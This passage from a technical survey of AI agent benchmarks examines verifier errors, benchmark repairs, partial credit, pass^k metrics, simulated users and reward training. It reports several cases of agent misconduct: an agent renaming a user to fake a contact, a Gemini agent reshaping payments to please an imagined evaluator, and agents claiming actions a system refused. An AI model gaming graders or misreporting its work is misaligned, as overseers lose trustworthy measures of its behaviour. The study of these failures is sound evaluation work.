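| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
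| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow records and fields | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The verdict was wrong for 23 of the 150 runs, or 15.3%. Checker errors accounted for 10.7 percentage points and broken tasks for 4.7. In AssistantBench, agents ran into search engines that didn't work and pages where they had to prove they were human. In one OSWorld task, agents had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

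With 150 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the total is 10.4% to 22.0%. The estimate also depends on who reads the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, Claude Sonnet considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one group of people 13.5%, and the other group 20.2%. These were harder cases than average, but even careful readers disagreed about whether the agent had done its job.

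Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 checker errors instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. A designer who saves only the actions and the final verdict will therefore miss many cases where correct work was marked as failed.

Gan and colleagues found a similar rate with GPT-5.5 as the agent. They reviewed its failures on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks, in four set-ups. Of 468 runs marked as failed, 47 (10.0%) had succeeded.

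### Why WorkArena had no wrong failures

WorkArena's result is encouraging for business benchmarks because its verifiers read stored records. Many of its tasks also specify the exact value of each field, so a correct record is unlikely to differ from the expected one. WebArena's five checker errors all came from matching the text of answers. In one, the agent correctly listed the five of a forum's top ten posts that recommend a single book, but the verifier rejected its answer.

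Checking the end state can't be the whole explanation, because OSWorld's verifiers also do that and still rejected eight correct runs. The difference may be that OSWorld tasks often end in a document or a picture, which an agent can get right in many ways, whereas a ticket's priority is either "high" or not. If so, a business task that ends in a free-text note or a flexible schedule would have the same problem.

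Alternatively, the agents may have failed too badly to expose any faults, since an agent has to be fairly capable to find a valid solution that the designer missed. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". AgentRewardBench's experts also found the rules too strict on WorkArena++, which uses the same ServiceNow platform.

The sample is small, too. For zero errors in n runs, the upper end of the type of 95% interval that Dong and colleagues use is:

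z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

With n = 24, the upper limit is 3.84 / 27.84, or about 14%. If 14% of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would have about a 2.7% chance of containing no wrong verdicts (0.86²⁴). At 5%, the chance would be 29%. A designer would need about 190 failed runs without a wrong verdict to lower the upper limit to 2%.

But chance is a poor explanation for the whole difference from WebArena. If wrong failures were equally common in the two benchmarks, all five would fall among the 23 WebArena runs only about 2% of the time.

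Even if the true rate of wrong failures were zero, that wouldn't prove the verifiers are sound, because a verifier that passes everything never fails correct work. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) therefore looks for incorrect work that passes, using runs edited to leave a form unsubmitted or fill in a field outside the task.

### Repairing WebArena

*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks. It clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired checks that didn't match their tasks, and verified the stored data for tasks that change something. For the baseline agent tested, these changes reduced incorrect failure verdicts by about 11%.

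Agents now have to answer in a fixed format, with separate fields for the type of work, the outcome and any data. A program converts dates, currencies and other common types to a standard form before comparing them. In an example from the documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the agent has to report the number of orders in each month. It writes "Jan" and "March", and both match the reference answer.

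The new format also turns some passes into failures, so repairing a benchmark can lower a score as well as raise it. When a task asked for data and the agent only opened the right page, the original verifier could pass the run. The new verifier fails it because the agent must also report that it retrieved data.

Each run comes with a record of the browser's network traffic, so a designer can correct a check and regrade old runs without repeating them. But some checks require a specific request from the browser, which an agent that does the same work through an API may never send. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares a browser agent with one that uses APIs. To grade both fairly, it keeps many of the repaired instructions but goes back to WebArena's checks on answers and website state. Its main comparison uses 581 tasks.

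Repaired tasks can also break again. *Web$hell* (2026) dropped 23 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data they need could no longer be downloaded. Counting those tasks as failures would have lowered an agent's score by up to 2.8 percentage points.

### Repairing OSWorld

About ten people spent two months on the problems that users had reported in OSWorld. They added alternative reference results and gave full marks for matching any of them. They also made the checks ignore differences that don't affect the content, such as a dollar sign in a currency cell. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checks rather than the instructions, so that scores would stay comparable.

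XLANG Lab then ran the agents again. The best reached 60.76%, compared with about 72% for people in the original study. On the *OSWorld* website, the lab asks users of the new version to compare their results only with these new scores. The lab had also replaced some websites and moved the benchmark to different machines, so a change in an agent's score doesn't show how much the better checks contributed.

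After the repair, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks in common use and still found serious errors in about 10%. One task is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but its check also requires noon as the time of day. Another is to zoom out "a little bit" from 260%, but its check would accept 10%.

Epoch AI also found that the repair had changed most of the instructions, which doesn't match XLANG Lab's account, and that a further 10% had changed since. All eight OSWorld checker errors that Dong and colleagues found are in the repaired version.

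### From the reported score to the true one

Let p be the share of runs that truly succeed. Let b be the share of those successes that the verifier fails, and a the share of true failures that it passes. The reported score is then:

score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose an agent scores 40%, so 60 of every 100 runs are marked as failed. If 10.7% of those 60 runs were marked incorrectly, as in the audit, about 6.4 of them succeeded (0.107 × 60). If no failed runs were marked as passed, the true success rate is about 46%. The confidence interval for the checker's error rate is 6.7% to 16.6%, which puts the true success rate between 44% and 50%.

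The 10.7% is a share of failures, but b is a share of true successes, so b is 6.4 / 46.4, or 13.8%. The formula then gives 0.464 × (1 − 0.138) = 0.40, the reported score.

Broken tasks need a different correction, because they provide no information about the agent. If 4.7% of the 60 failures come from broken tasks, the designer should remove those 2.8 runs from the total. The success rate becomes 46.4 / 97.2, or 47.7%.

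Rules can also pass runs that should have failed, which inflates the score. The AgentRewardBench experts rejected 16.2% of the runs that the benchmarks' rules had passed. At that rate, this agent would lose 6.5 of its 40 passes, almost exactly canceling the 6.4 wrong failures. Both Dong and colleagues and Gan and colleagues audited only failures, and such an audit can never lower a score. A designer should review some of the passed runs before concluding that an agent is better than its score suggests.

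The share of failures that are wrong also changes as agents improve. The next table keeps b at 13.8% and assumes no wrong passes.

| True success | Reported score | Share of failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 46% | 40% | 11% |
| 80% | 69% | 36% |
| 95% | 82% | 72% |

A strong agent makes few mistakes, so most of its recorded failures can be verifier errors. b may change too, for example if better agents find more unusual solutions. Either way, a designer can't measure the share of failures caused by verifier errors once with weak agents and apply it to later ones.

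### When the errors change a ranking

If the verifier has the same a and b for two agents, the difference between their scores is:

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − a − b)

The better agent still scores higher as long as a + b is less than 1, but its lead shrinks. With a = 0 and b = 13.8%, a true lead of 10 points becomes 8.6 points.

Agents can be ranked in the wrong order when the verifier rejects one agent's correct work more often than another's. Suppose one agent succeeds in 50% of runs but tends to answer in full sentences, and the verifier rejects 20% of its successes. Another succeeds in 46% and gives short answers, and the verifier rejects only 5% of its successes. The reported scores are 50 × 0.80 = 40% and 46 × 0.95 = 43.7%, so the worse agent ranks higher. Similarly, a check that looks for browser requests would underrate an agent that works through an API.

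This may be why WebArena's rules ranked GPT-4o below Qwen2.5-VL, while the AgentRewardBench experts ranked GPT-4o higher. If the rules had passed no failed attempts, they would have rejected about 39% of GPT-4o's successes and 11% of Qwen's.

Marking correct work as failed can also distort a comparison between two versions of the same agent. Gan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with a limit of 15 or 25 steps, and with or without written guides to individual tasks. The guides, available for 143 of the 165 tasks, explained details such as which report to open and which dates to enter.

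| Set-up | Tasks passed, original verdicts | Tasks passed after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guides | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps, guides | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps, no guides | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps, guides | 51 | 63 |

Under the original verdicts, the agent without guides appeared to complete six fewer tasks when it had ten extra steps. After the review, the difference is one task. The guides originally appeared not to help at 15 steps, but after the review they add three tasks. Neither that gain nor the six tasks they added at 25 steps is statistically significant. A developer who trusted the original verdicts might have cut the step limit to fix a problem that was mostly in the verifier.

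## Turning verdicts into a score

Benchmarks usually report one number per agent, such as 66.5%. That number depends on whether unfinished work earns credit, how many times the agent tried each task, and how the benchmark counted runs that crashed.

### Full passes and partial credit

Suppose a task has ten checks and an agent satisfies each one 95% of the time. If the checks are independent, the agent passes the whole task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 27 checks, it passes only 25% of the time. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to the desktop benchmark, has about 27 checkpoints per task. It replaced pass-or-fail scoring with partial credit because an agent that made no progress got the same mark as one that missed only the final step.

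Checks are rarely independent. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account will fail most of them, so full passes are usually more common than the formula predicts. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) accounts for this dependence in its partial score by counting a check as failed if an earlier check it relies on failed.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, divided each of their 175 office tasks into checkpoints worth different numbers of points. An agent's score on a task is:

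score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if it passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns eight of ten points scores 0.40, and one that earns all ten scores 1. Partial progress therefore counts, but half the credit depends on finishing the task. The best agent tested, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of the available points overall, and about 26% on the tasks it didn't complete.

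The gap between checkpoint scores and completion rates can be much wider on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in real business applications. Most of the tasks take over 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 had a checkpoint score of 43.9 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 had 37.0, but each completed only four tasks.

### What partial credit hides

Partly finished business work can be worse than none. In one *Bank-World* task (Rupawalla, 2026), an agent must divide $40,000 among three partners. All 32 attempts by four models paid out exactly $40,000, but 15 gave one partner $165 too much and the others $96.25 and $68.75 too little. A checkpoint for the correct total would give those 15 attempts credit, even though the bank would have to recover money from a customer.

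An agent can also earn points by taking a bad shortcut. One agent in TheAgentCompany couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to contact, so it renamed another user to match that colleague's name. A checkpoint that checked only for a message to someone with the right name would have passed it.

A benchmark can limit this problem by giving dangerous mistakes more weight, as *VibeLifeBench* (2026) does for leaks of personal information and breaches of a budget. Bank-World instead gives a score of zero when an agent fails a mandatory requirement. In 41 attempts, agents paid without approval or paid a different amount from the one approved, and all scored zero. A zero is better for mistakes that a company would never accept in exchange for good work elsewhere. *Agent-Diff* gives a zero for any unwanted change.

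The choice of score can change which agent looks best. On Bank-World's 25 single-turn tasks, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438), but Opus completed more attempts in full (42.0% against 38.5%). Gemini had 28 partly successful attempts out of 200 and Opus had four. These attempts scored about 0.9 on average, so Gemini's lead came from nearly complete work. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

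*ClawForge* (2026) calculates both a full-pass rate and a partial score from the same checks. For business tasks, the full-pass rate should be the main result, because it is the share of jobs that nobody has to finish or correct. Benchmarks can report the partial score beside it for developers.

### One success or repeated success

The simplest measure of success is pass@1, the average share of single attempts that pass. For k attempts at the same task, pass@k is the probability that at least one passes, and pass^k is the probability that all of them pass.

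Pass@k suits work such as programming, where a developer can generate several solutions, test them and keep one that works. τ-bench (Yao et al.) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a customer who receives the wrong refund doesn't benefit from the agent's success with the previous customer.

If an agent passes c of n runs on a task, the unbiased estimates are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

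pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The first formula gives the share of those choices in which every run passed. The second subtracts from 1 the share in which every run failed. The benchmark averages each estimate over its tasks.

Suppose two agents attempt two tasks ten times each. Agent A passes the first task nine times and the second three times. Agent B passes each task six times. For k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of a task's ten runs.

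| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on each task | 9 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass^3, first task | 84/120 = 70.0% | 20/120 = 16.7% |
| pass^3, second task | 1/120 = 0.8% | 20/120 = 16.7% |
| **pass^3, average** | **35.4%** | **16.7%** |
| **pass@3, average** | **85.4%** | **96.7%** |

The agents have the same average, but a manager could give Agent A the first kind of task and keep the second for people. Agent B is unreliable at both. It has a higher pass@3, but that helps only if someone can recognise a failed attempt and undo its effects before trying again.

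### Twenty attempts at 507 tasks

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of ThinkingBox-Bench's 507 tasks. These are the results for five of them.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks passed every time | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
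| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on single attempts, but Opus passed nearly twice as many tasks without failing any attempt. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 also have similar averages but very different records over 20 runs.

Claude Opus 5's failures cluster on certain tasks. It passed 241 tasks every time and never passed 106. If every task were equally hard for it, it would have a 66.5% chance of passing each run, and the probability of passing a given task 20 times in a row would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. Qwen's failures are more scattered. It passed 415 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

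The task counts are safer to compare than the pass^20 column. With 20 runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks passed every time, which for Qwen is 38/507, or 7.5%. Li and colleagues instead use (c/20)²⁰, where c is the number of passes. This gives some credit to a task with 19 passes (0.95²⁰, or 36%) and raises Qwen's figure to 10.93%. They chose this formula because the unbiased estimate of pass^k is zero for every task with fewer than k passes, so it can't separate weak models. But Opus's 47.53% is exactly 241/507, so they seem to have used the unbiased estimate for that model.

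An agent may never pass a task because the task is too hard for it or because the verifier rejects correct work. Results from other agents can help distinguish these cases. Opus never passed 106 tasks and Kimi-K3 never passed 31, so Kimi-K3 must have passed at least 75 of the tasks that Opus never did. The verifiers for those 75 accept some solution, though they could still be rejecting a different valid one that Opus tends to produce.

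If no agent passes a task, someone has to read the runs. In Bank-World, all 32 attempts at a task about supplier payments failed. Rupawalla traced one failure and found that the agent had read how much of a loan the customer had already drawn but left it out of the calculation. The agent had made a real mistake, so the designer could reasonably keep the task.

### Why the runs failed

Li and colleagues used a program to give each failed ThinkingBox-Bench run one main label. Averaged over 14 models, the shares were:

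| Label | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 79.9% | The system refuses to change an employee's access, but the agent says it has done so |
| Wrong update | 10.3% | An insurance customer gets a third payment extension when the limit is two |
| Incomplete resolution | 7.0% | The agent ends with an unfinished sentence and leaves the customer's request unresolved |
| No change made | 2.9% | The agent finds a ticket about a missing parcel but doesn't put it on hold |

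The program checks for unresolved tool errors first, so a run with both a tool error and a wrong update counts only as a tool-use failure. That label also covers unsuccessful searches and refused actions, so the first figure doesn't mean that agents wrote badly formed tool calls in 80% of failures.

The database shows what a company would have to repair. Among the failed runs that Li and colleagues used in their comparison with cruder graders, 78% left a wrong value in at least one field, 43% had an extra record or change, and 25% lacked something required. These categories overlap. Extra records and changes are especially worrying because a person who finishes an incomplete job may not notice an extra record elsewhere.

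### Changing the simulated user

An agent's score also depends on the language model that plays the customer. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and changed only the simulated user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini as the user to 79.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each pairing attempted each task only once, so some of the 15.2-point range is due to chance. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also identifies sensitivity to the user model as one of τ-bench's problems.

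Some simulated users abandoned their goal or ended the conversation too early, which reduced the agent's pass rate by about 52 percentage points on average. More often, they gave information before the agent asked for it. In one telecom task, the customer's first message included a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. This hardly affected the pass rate, but it made the task easier than its author intended. In 24.4% of successful runs, the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions.

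In ThinkingBox-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer for every agent. When Li and colleagues used two language models to audit 19,390 of the customer's replies, the models flagged 6.33% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Two people each reviewed 60 flagged replies and confirmed only about half, so the true rate may be lower. The flagged share ranged from 0.39% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.88% with GPT-5.2. Using the same simulated customer for every agent is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the customer is equally reliable with each one.

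### Crashes, tools and time limits

Benchmarks differ in how they score technical faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs crash before the agent starts, and 450 of the other 900 pass. The score is 45% if the crashes count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. ThinkingBox-Bench counts them as failures. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, reports both rates.

Repeating a crashed run is fairer to the agent, provided the agent didn't cause the crash. If those runs were repeated too, an agent could get another attempt by breaking its environment. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) replaced or continued 345 interrupted runs to obtain 768 scored ones, but it counted a run as failed if the agent's work used up the computer's memory. *InfraBench* (2026) repeats runs that fail during set-up and grades any damage the agent does afterwards.

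*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench, excluded about 27% of runs because of infrastructure errors. It kept runs that reached the time limit and graded what the agent had done by then, and 11.8% of those runs passed. The weakest agents ran out of time more often than they submitted a wrong result, so a longer limit might have changed their scores.

Missing grades are harder to notice than crashes. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined two agent designs on τ-bench's airline tasks, one general-purpose and one built for that benchmark. The general agent trailed by 13 percentage points on 41 tasks. But the software graded only runs where the conversation ended in a particular way, and it recorded the rest as failures. It had graded just 51% of the general agent's runs. When Liu graded the others, the general agent's success rate rose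 from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

Most of that gain came from tasks where the database should stay unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, the general agent's pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%, but the agent had made the correct change in all 23 newly passed runs.

The agent's tools also affect its score. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adapted TheAgentCompany's tasks for agents that call tools instead of using a text-based browser. Agents given the right tools for each task scored 13.79 points higher than browser agents on average and cost 54% less. Agents that had to search for the tools themselves gained 5.39 points. A published score therefore applies to a model with a particular set of tools and limits, and a company that uses the model in another set-up may get a different result.

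### When the verdict becomes a reward

Developers can also use a verifier to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for each attempt at a task, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. Li and colleagues used the ThinkingBox verdict, 1 or 0, as the reward. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on tasks separate from the 507 in the benchmark, and its pass@1 rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, putting it ahead of GPT-6 Astra on average success. The gain ranged from about 4 points on retail tasks to 15 on the bank's IT-support tasks.

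The model attempted each training task eight times, and the method, called GRPO, compared each attempt's reward with the average for the group. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. For a task with success probability p, the chance of a mixed group is:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is about 99% when p is 0.5, but only 34% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Li and colleagues therefore chose 187 tasks that the model could solve sometimes but not almost always. A benchmark also needs some very easy and very hard tasks to show the range of an agent's ability, so a good set of test tasks isn't necessarily a good training set.

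Partial credit gives the model something to learn from even when every attempt fails. But it can teach the model to collect easy points and stop, for example by opening a ticket for every request without resolving any of the requests.

Verifier errors do more harm in training than in testing. A wrong pass in a test inflates the score, but in training it rewards the mistake and makes it more likely. If the verifier accepts an unchanged database as a refusal, a model can earn the reward without answering the customer. Failing a valid solution discourages the model from using it. The ThinkingBox reward ignores the final message in most tasks, so those tasks don't reward the model for telling the customer accurately what it did.

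Faulty simulated users may cause a similar problem. Jain and Sandhu found that when users volunteered information too early, successful agents made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. An agent trained with such users could learn to skip questions that real customers need to hear, although Jain and Sandhu didn't train one to test this.

Agents already sometimes act on guesses about the grader. In a development run of Bank-World, Gemini considered posting one $204 credit but reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions", so it posted $121 and $83 separately. Either choice was fine for the customer, but a model that learns to satisfy an imagined checker could make worse choices elsewhere. Developers should therefore test a trained agent with checks and a simulated user that weren't used in training.

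### What to report with the score

Readers need to know how precise a score is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of programming tasks. An agent's pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run per task they used. A two-point improvement after one run of each version of an agent may therefore be due only to chance.

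More runs per task help with this comparison, but they don't replace a larger set of tasks. Claude Opus 5's 10,140 ThinkingBox-Bench runs would give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points if they were independent, but the standard error across tasks is 1.9 points, because 20 runs of one task are weak evidence of how the agent would do on another. Li and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 runs together.

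A useful report would give at least the following details, shown here for Claude Opus 5 on ThinkingBox-Bench.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks, runs and rule for passing | 507 tasks, 20 runs each, every check must pass |
| Average success and 95% interval | 66.50% (62.78–70.20%) |
| Repeated success | 241 tasks passed every time, 106 never |
| Results by type of work | From 49.95% in travel bookings to 80.71% in retail |
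| Simulated user | GPT-5.4-mini, at most ten follow-up messages |
| Limits on the agent | Medium reasoning effort, 4,096 tokens per response |
| Technical faults | Counted as failures |

The report should also give the number of technical faults and the share of runs that the verifier actually graded. The score of an agent that does nothing and the error rates from an audit of the verifier would help readers interpret the main result. Harmful changes to the data need a separate line. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

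Finally, the report should name the version of the verifier. When Liu rescored stored runs with a corrected version of τ²-bench's banking checks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
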